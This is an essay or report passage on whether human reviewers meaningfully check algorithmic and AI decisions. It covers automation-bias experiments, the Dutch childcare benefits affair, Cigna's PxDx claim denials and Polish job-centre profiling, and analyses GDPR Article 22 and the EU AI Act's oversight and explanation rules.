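
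### When checking means doing the work again

With a risk score, the model and the reviewer have different jobs. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, consider this division workable. The model does one narrow task with a known error rate. The reviewer decides whether the result makes sense given everything else about the case, and does not have to check the model's calculations.

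Relins and Birks argue that the division breaks down when police forces use general-purpose AI, such as a language model, to summarise evidence or assess a situation in prose, because the model is doing the analyst's job. To find a mistake in the analysis, reviewers must already know the correct one or work it out themselves, so either they didn't need the model or they are repeating the work it was supposed to save them. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot get the full time saving and still have meaningful review. They want forces to pause operational use of such models until researchers have found ways to test them for particular policing tasks.

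Checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it, so the argument is too sweeping as it stands. If a language model outputs £1,240 as the figure on the courier's March payslip and gives the page number, a caseworker can check it in seconds. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more promising results for open-ended work, such as writing text or making images, than for decisions. In open-ended work, humans and AI together scored 0.19 above the better of the two working alone, although the figure is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

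Relins and Birks make a stronger case about what a summary leaves out. Suppose the courier's file is 60 pages long, and the employer's letter about fuel refunds is on page 47. The model's summary correctly gives the income on the form, the income on the payslips and the £400 difference between them, but does not mention the letter. A caseworker can check every statement in the summary and find no errors, but has to read the file to discover the letter.

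## How reviewers behave in experiments and in offices

Caseworkers may trust the summary so much that they never open the courier's file and miss the letter on page 47, or so little that they read all 60 pages of every file and the office gains nothing from the model. Most of the evidence about both mistakes comes from experiments, because offices rarely record what their reviewers would have decided without the model.

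### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing the courier's claim because of the score, although the fuel receipts are in the file, and an error of omission by noticing odd figures in another claim but paying it because the model did not flag it.

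Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study shows how people respond to advice they think comes from AI but provides little evidence of how often a real product would mislead them.

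The opposite mistake is unwarranted distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it even though it still does better than they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in ten of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that some lost trust in a system after an error even though it was performing as expected. The improved model that flagged the courier is wrong about one flagged claim in five. A caseworker who finds that the first two flagged claims of the week are sound may decide that the model is useless, although at that error rate both flags will be wrong in about one of every 25 pairs.

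Distrust is sometimes warranted, and ignoring a tool that offers nothing useful is a sensible way to save time. Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new tool for predicting reoffending. Some called it "useless". Pruss attributed this more to organisational factors than to fear of computers. The state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of protest, and judges received little information about it.

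Researchers can't detect either mistake from agreement rates alone. They need cases with known answers and a comparison between people who saw the machine's advice and people who didn't.

### Laypeople and a bail score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, made this comparison with 554 people recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a computer's estimate. Courts had in fact released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened and could grade every answer:

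reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 otherwise. A participant who predicted 30% for someone who stayed out of trouble earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

People earned 0.756 on average without the computer's help and 0.786 with it. The computer alone earned 0.807, so the participants would have done better to copy it. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw its estimates beat it. The more confident participants did worse, and participants' opinions of the computer's accuracy had no detectable connection with how accurate it had been in the cases they saw.

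The computer also influenced people unevenly. Green and Chen measured its influence on predictions about each defendant as

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

The influence of the computer's estimate is (t − c) ÷ (r − c), where c is the average prediction of people who did not see the estimate, t is the average of those who did, and r is the estimate itself. If people predict 30% without the estimate, the estimate is 50%, and people who see it predict 44%, the influence is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. When the computer's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Part of the gap arose because participants gave extra weight to earlier convictions, which the computer had already counted and which black defendants had more of on average.

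In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which reports a larger experiment from later that year, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people to predict what defendants would do and 732 to predict who would default on a loan. This time they presented the score in several ways, and some participants saw an explanation listing which facts had pushed the estimate up or down. The explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. In the loan task, people who saw it relied more on the computer when its estimates were better, but in the bail task they relied on the computer less.

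Other participants learned the actual outcome after each prediction, and this made their predictions worse. A defendant either gets into trouble or doesn't, so many participants started to answer 0% or 100%, which are poor estimates of risk.

A score can also change how people weigh competing goals. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that people who saw risk scores became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less government loan aid. They were supposed to weigh the risk of default against the good a loan could do, but they saw a score only for the risk.

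The participants were not judges or loan officers. In the bail experiment they saw the facts the computer used plus each defendant's race and sex, and in the loan experiment they saw only the facts the computer used. They could not telephone anybody or ask for a payslip. They had no U, in the previous section's terms, so most of their departures from the score could only be noise.

### How far the gloomy picture extends

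Green later surveyed 41 laws and official documents that provide for human oversight of government algorithms. Some require only that a person be involved, while others call for reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the system and to consider all the relevant information. Green argues that reviewers can't reliably do what these policies expect. When people are free to override an algorithm, they mostly make its decisions worse. Explanations don't help, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green therefore proposes that agencies produce evidence that human review works before they adopt an algorithm.

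Professionals have done no better in at least one large experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and participants followed the two systems equally often. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reports that in the same experiment the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Herbert, the manager who may have rejected April because of a hidden bias, would be typical of this group. The company would have protected April better by buying a fairer system than by relying on him to notice discrimination.

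But Green's verdict is broader than these experiments can support. Green acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had information beyond the score, caught many wrong scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises two studies of real decisions, in which human discretion made one system fairer and the other less fair. In the first, by Cheng and colleagues, workers at the same hotline reduced the gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases they sent for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that following the algorithm alone would have produced. In the second, by Albright, judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones.

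### One applicant, two scores

The same paper reports the most direct test so far of whether experts follow a score in real decisions. In the 2021–22 admissions season, a selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The score estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions. Hansol Lee and colleagues built two models to produce the scores, one trained on a single year of old applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2%).

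For every application, the researchers chose at random which of the two models' scores the officers would see. This avoided the ethical problem of inventing bad scores for real applicants. It also allowed a clean comparison, because when one model rated an applicant 4 and the other 7, the score shown did not depend on anything about the applicant.

The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants shown with the higher of their two scores and 4.0% of those shown with the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. If the officers had simply followed the score, applicants shown with the higher one would have been admitted much more often than the others.

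Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether officers paid little attention to the scores or took them seriously but knew that a point or two means little. It also doesn't show that officers were checking the models or catching their mistakes, because there is no correct answer to who should get into a university. Nor does it show that the models were fair or suitable for the job. They explicitly warn against treating the result as an endorsement of putting a human in the loop.

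The result is also less precise than it first appears. The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point, but a lucky score could still matter a good deal to an applicant. Someone whose chance of admission rose from 4% to 5% would be a quarter more likely to get in.

The officers differed from Green and Chen's participants in ways that probably mattered. They were experienced, and they had recommendation letters that neither model had been given. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to look first and did not use it to admit or reject anyone automatically. Kosuke Imai and colleagues likewise found that giving a judge a bail score had little overall effect on decisions in a courtroom experiment (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). People with plenty of other information seem less likely to be swayed by a score,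 but this is a guess, because neither experiment varied the amount of information.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Many policies assume that reviewers would catch more mistakes if they were shown explanations of the machine's output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw a standard AI model's diagnosis in some cases and, in others, one from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw explanations, which were pictures highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray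 that had most influenced the model.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its picture explanations than they were alone. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

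A picture of this kind shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not how. A clinician may take a highlighted patch over the lung as a sign of pneumonia, although the model might highlight the same patch in a healthy lung. If the patient's age decided the diagnosis, the highlighted X-ray would not show this clearly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

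Written explanations can work better, or do more harm. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and then saw what an AI system suggested. When the suggestion was wrong and differed from their choice, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time if it came with a written explanation, compared with 36.9% for experienced people. Bar charts misled the experienced people more often than text did. These are simple counts without a statistical test, so the exact ranking may not hold up, but people who switch to a wrong answer 73.3% of the time are probably not checking carefully.

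Two trials measured separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used advice from a system that combined more than one kind of data.

| Trial | Followed right advice, without and with an explanation | Resisted wrong advice, without and with an explanation |
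|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Combined data | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

On the LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model helped on both counts. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so the figures imply that people with explanations answered about 73% of the questions correctly and people without them about 49%. Even people with explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

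In the other trial, explanations only made people agree more. The apparent fall in resistance to wrong advice could be chance, and the paper cautions that the result is no evidence that people became better at telling right from wrong. An explanation like this can still raise accuracy, if the machine is usually right:

change in accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the change in how often people follow right advice, and b is the change in how often they resist wrong advice. With a = 4.7 points and b = −2.3, a system that is right 80% of the time would gain 3.3 points. The original model in the imagined benefits office is right about only 30% of the claims it flags, so the two effects would roughly cancel out there. Yet reviewers' ability to catch mistakes matters far more when the model is poor.

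The LSAT trial probably went better because the question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader who doubts a step in the explanation can check it against the text. Something similar may explain the results of a fact-checking experiment with about 200 participants. In earlier studies, explanations that summarised the case for a verdict in persuasive prose had misled people, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations which pointed to particular passages in the evidence did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They did not noticeably reduce reliance on wrong advice either, according to the statistics in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiment. Participants said they used the explanations more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

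If a person who is sued doesn't respond, a court may rule for the other side by default, provided that the paperwork meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that checked the papers against each requirement. The assistant did better than unassisted people on all of them. People who used it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones. For most requirements, people using the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

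So an explanation is most useful when the reader can check it against other evidence. One that can't be checked still influences the reader, because giving reasons makes an answer sound considered. A caseworker who sees only a number may wonder why the courier's claim looks suspicious and start searching the file. A caseworker who is told the reason is a £400 difference can confirm that difference from the payslips, and may then feel more certain of fraud and stop looking.

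Practice with an algorithm doesn't necessarily teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people still hadn't learned to do so after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

### Flagged without a reason in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded back money that many of them had been entitled to. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning model to assign risk scores to benefit applications. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this use discriminatory.

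An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that this official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The official therefore began with a suspicion but did not know what it was about, and could not answer a claimant who asked what was wrong.

An explanation might have helped here. If the screen had shown that the applicant's nationality had raised the score, the official would have been in the same position as Herbert when he sees April's college and postcode, and could no longer have used ignorance as an excuse. But somebody would still have had to be willing to hear an objection to the model, and the authority itself had chosen nationality as an input.

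An explanation of the model would also not have prevented the harshest part of the affair, the repayment demands. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes how the authority reclaimed a family's entire benefit for the year over a small shortfall or a missing document, which could leave parents owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials and courts believed for years that the law required this, so even an official who understood the model perfectly would have sent the bills. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of whole childminding agencies, with no score involved.

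### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to one of the company's doctors to reject. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

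ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), based on internal documents, that the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that average, they could have spent a full minute on at most one claim in fifty, even if they spent no time on the rest. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

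Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine procedures by automatically approving claims with the right codes. The company has also said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that no patient goes without care because of its reviews, since they happen after treatment. The distinction from AI is reasonable, but these answers don't explain how a doctor can review a claim in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose claim is denied after a test also has to pay for it.

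The PxDx rule in the Cigna case is easy to understand. It is a list, and the reason for each refusal is that the codes don't match. A doctor who read that reason would fully understand the recommendation but still not know whether the patient had needed the test, because that answer would be in the medical record.

### One change in 170 in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers in a computer, which assigned the profile that determined what kinds of help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little. The state kept the scoring rules secret from the people it profiled.

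Officially, the clerk made the decision and could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases. Their reasons for not doing so included a lack of time to think about each case, fear of criticism from superiors, and the belief that the computer was objective.

This count would miss clerks who got the profile they wanted by recording an answer differently. Still, it is hard to believe that 24 questions placed 169 out of 170 people correctly, especially since clerks mentioned time pressure and fear. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had set out the system's rules improperly, and the government scrapped the system in 2019.

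### What an explanation would cure

These offices had different problems, and a better explanation would solve only some of them. TechDispatch (2025), an EDPS series, identifies three mistaken assumptions about human overseers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the task. An explanation mainly addresses the first. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a similar list for clinicians, who need the knowledge to judge a system, room to think, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene.

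Missing information was the Dutch officials' most obvious problem, and the one an explanation would have helped with most. But an official needed to know both why the model had picked out a family and whether that family had done anything wrong. An explanation of the model would have covered only the first. To find out the second, the official would still have had to check the childcare contract and the payments.

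Shortage of time is a different problem, because an explanation takes time to read. Even at two minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 10,000 hours instead of 100. Time pressure can do harm without making mistakes more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers were too small for a proper statistical test.

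Reviewers may lack authority even where the rules seem to grant it. The Allegheny County hotline workers could not decide on their own to skip investigating a flagged report. The Dutch officials could have discovered that a family had made one trivial mistake and still felt obliged to reclaim everything. In such cases, a good explanation helps reviewers see errors that they are not allowed to correct.

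Incentives can make an explanation useless or misleading. An insurer saves money on each refusal that a patient doesn't contest, and according to a company document found by ProPublica, only 5% of patients were expected to appeal PxDx denials. A doctor whose employer values speed has little reason to look for grounds to pay, and a fluent explanation under each refusal would make the decision look more carefully considered than it was.

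Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from changing the computer's decision. If a profile turned out to be wrong, a Polish clerk who had left it unchanged could share the responsibility with the computer, but one who had changed it was solely responsible. An explanation might help a little. If the clerk could see that the system had counted a two-year gap in employment as idleness, and knew that the person had been caring for a parent, the clerk would have a concrete reason to write in the file, though a superior might not accept it.

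### Deciding before seeing the score

Green and Chen tested a simple remedy in their larger 2019 experiment. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the computer's estimate and could revise their answer. In the bail task, people who did this scored an average of 0.782, compared with 0.774 for those who saw the estimate from the start and 0.750 for those who never saw it. The computer alone scored 0.803. The ranking was the same in the loan task.

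The racial disparity in their responses shrank much more. When the computer's estimate was higher than their own, the difference in its influence on predictions about black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Participants also learned from the computer. Their first predictions, made before they saw its estimate for that case, were better than those of people who never saw any estimates, and in the bail task they improved as the experiment went on.

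The gain in accuracy is small, and it came from laypeople who had nothing else to go on. Later evidence from doctors is less clear about which order is better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from this year by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis both when doctors saw its opinion first and when they consulted it second. The doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either arrangement.

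Recording a first judgment also doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The pathology experts had all recorded one, but they switched to the AI's side of the relevant threshold 67 times, and 38 of these changes were for the worse. The researchers know this only because they had the first estimates. In an ordinary office, where the reviewer records one decision after seeing the score, those 38 mistakes would look the same as cases in which an expert had examined the sample and agreed with the AI.

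This may be the best reason for a job centre to adopt the practice. If Polish clerks had recorded their own choice of profile before seeing the computer's, the ministry could have seen how often the two differed and how often clerks deferred to the computer. It could then have interpreted the figure of 0.58%. If clerks had independently chosen the same profile nearly every time, the system would have been harmless and perhaps unnecessary. If they had disagreed with it in a fifth of cases and then changed their minds, somebody could have asked them why.

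DWP goes further by never showing staff the score from its advances model, but staff then lose anything the score might have taught them. Both approaches depend on reviewers having enough time to form their own view. Cigna doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case according to ProPublica, would not have had time to write one down.

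## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Doctors signed Cigna's refusals, but whether 1.2 seconds counts as a review depends on what the law requires the reviewer to do and understand. European, British and American rules differ, but most require the reviewer to understand more about the case than about the score.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree, such as refusing them a loan. According to *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, an organisation may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with them makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises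 it. The organisation must also provide safeguards, including letting the person obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could escape these rules by paying someone to click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities therefore said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

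A caseworker who reads the courier's payslips, asks about the fuel receipts and is free to pay the claim seems to pass this test without knowing why the model flagged it. The guidelines don't specify what the reviewer has to be competent at. Herbert, the human resources manager, knows a lot about hiring but can't tell when the ranking system is wrong. He counts as competent if professional skill is enough, but not if he must also be able to judge the system's recommendation.

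### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A person known in court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after a poor report from SCHUFA and asked how the agency had arrived at it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision. According to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the case, the bank relied heavily on the score, but one of its employees made the final decision.

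The EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise OQ might get no explanation of the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but wouldn't have to explain it, while the bank would have to explain it but generally wouldn't have the information.

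The ruling depends on how much the score influenced the decision. It does not set out what a bank employee would have to understand to count as having made the decision themselves. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. This suggests that employees deferred to SCHUFA, but careful employees might also have agreed with most of its low scores. The Court of Justice gave no percentage for "strongly", so a bank whose staff lend to one low-scoring applicant in ten can't be sure whether it relies "strongly" on the score.

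### What Uber's reviewers knew

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had come closer to asking about reviewers' knowledge eight months earlier. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. A lower court had accepted the company's claim that specialist staff investigated first. In April 2023, however, the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge.

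This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a driver can't see what happened in Uber's office, while the company can produce its training records and case notes. But the court did not have to specify whether the staff needed to know why the software flagged a particular driver, or only how to recognise a fraudulent trip. A fraud investigator could be very good at recognising fraudulent trips and still not notice that the software flagged some groups of drivers far too often.

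### An account that the person affected can use

In another case, the Court of Justice considered what the person affected must be able to understand. An Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so knowing it could only have confused her more.

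Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, nor does a description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

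That is a counterfactual explanation. It would help CK contest the decision if, for example, the agency had the wrong address, but it would not show her why people who move often are worse customers.

The case also dealt with trade secrets, one of its central issues according to Cuatrecasas' *Transparency in Automated Decisions* (2025). A company that considers its method secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

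The Court of Justice dealt with access requests again on 19 March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler*. The case, described on the legal news site Mondaq, was about abusive requests and involved a man who signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. It did not address how much human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22.

### A better review can mean fewer rights

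The safeguards in Article 22 apply to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that adds a competent reviewer may no longer have to provide them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that if a person has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and actually does so, the prohibition does not apply, and the right to human intervention has nothing to apply to because the review has already happened.

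Suppose a company rejects April in one of three ways:

| How the company decides | Is the decision solely automated? | What April can demand under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends the rejection | Yes | Human intervention, a chance to give her views, and a way to contest the decision |
| Herbert approves every recommendation without reading it | Yes, if April can get the facts established | The same, although the company will probably deny it |
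| Herbert reads her application and agrees with the system | No, unless the ranking already counts as the decision | Nothing |

Helbing's reasoning works for human intervention, because a right to a review that has just taken place adds little, although a second reviewer might disagree with the first. The reasoning works less well for the other safeguards, because a reviewer can consider a case without hearing from the person it concerns. Herbert can read April's application carefully and never ask about her plans, and a caseworker can study the courier's payslips and never hear about the fuel refund.

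April may also lose her clearest claim to information. Article 15 guarantees an account of the logic "at least" for the automated decisions covered by Article 22, which leaves room for a wider duty but doesn't clearly create one. So if the system misled Herbert, his sincere effort has made it harder for her to find out. She can still ask for her data and have mistakes corrected, and discrimination law still applies. A benefit claimant can usually appeal too.

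The SCHUFA ruling limits this side effect, since a bank employee's involvement did not protect the agency. The ruling's effect on an office that both calculates and reviews the score is less clear. The court was worried that if two organisations split the process, neither would provide the explanation, and this problem doesn't arise when one office does both. According to a Mondaq article on the ruling, a loan decision still falls outside the rules if a bank employee makes it after real reflection and not just for show.

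An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer does not improve its decisions. In experiments, reviewers often made an algorithm's decisions worse, so an applicant could lose the safeguards and also get a less accurate decision.

### A right that survives the reviewer

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and it does not contain the word "solely". A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

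Annex III of the Act lists the systems in question, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine who can get public benefits. April could therefore ask why the company rejected her even if Herbert had thought about her application for a week. The organisation that used the system, not its developer, has to answer, so Herbert's employer would need to know what part the ranking played in his decision.

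The company might not need to know much more. "The ranking placed you eleventh, and the manager agreed because others had more experience" arguably describes both the system's role and the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the system ranked April eleventh. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a stricter reading. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. On that reading, the company would have to disclose that April's college had lowered her rank.

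If the benefits office's model only flags the courier's claim and the caseworker refuses it because of the payslips, the office could say that it did not base its decision on the model's output. The courier could reply that nobody would have opened the file without the flag. Both statements would be true, and the wording of Article 86 doesn't settle which matters. Under paragraph 3, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so CK would continue to rely on the GDPR.

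### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a list of what a reviewer should understand. As set out in European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
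- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, using for example the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For the benefits office, understanding the model's limitations would mean knowing how often its flags are wrong, how many faulty claims it misses, and perhaps that it performs badly for people with unusual contracts. These facts describe the model's general performance. Only the law's third item, correct interpretation, concerns the individual score, and it refers to whatever tools are available. If the only tool is a list of Shapley values, correct interpretation might just mean knowing that the values don't show what causes errors.

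The Act treats oversight as a remedy for risks that remain after other measures. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy among these measures. The overseer is therefore not meant to make up for a system's bad design, although in practice they may be the first person to notice it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A provider can do that with a paragraph in the manual, but it can't reduce the overseer's caseload or ensure that managers tolerate disagreement. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary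 competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act prescribes how people must check the output of one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely by their face or another physical feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a mistaken match may do the most damage.

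### Whether Article 86 applies yet

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July EU lawmakers postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III.

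The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the lawmakers did not postpone. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies from that date with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not among them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also warns against assuming a general postponement and advises companies to check the date of each obligation.

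Article 86 may bind hardly anyone before December 2027. One obstacle is that it covers high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A court could get around this by treating a system's listing in Annex III as sufficient for Article 86 to apply.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for April. It applies the Act to "operators" of high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Operators include the organisations that use a system as well as those that sell it. Any system that makes a recommendation about April today is already in use before that date. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts her employer unless the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Public authorities have a final deadline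 of 2 August 2030, but private companies have none.

The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe it as a grace period that lets companies keep selling an unchanged design without extra requirements or certification. A duty to explain a decision to the person affected is not that kind of requirement. Lawmakers could also have added Article 86 to the list of exceptions if they had wanted to delay it. But the wording of Article 111(2) covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, and an employer's lawyer would certainly quote it. April can make a respectable claim for an explanation today, but she can't count on winning.

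April may not even know that she has a claim. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the May deal on the new regulation included fixed dates for this duty. The Act doesn't yet require April's employer to tell her about the system, because the duty is in a postponed section.

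### Negotiations over Article 22

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a general ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions, into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The proposal also specified that a company can treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticized the proposal as a move away from the ban that would make automated decisions easier.

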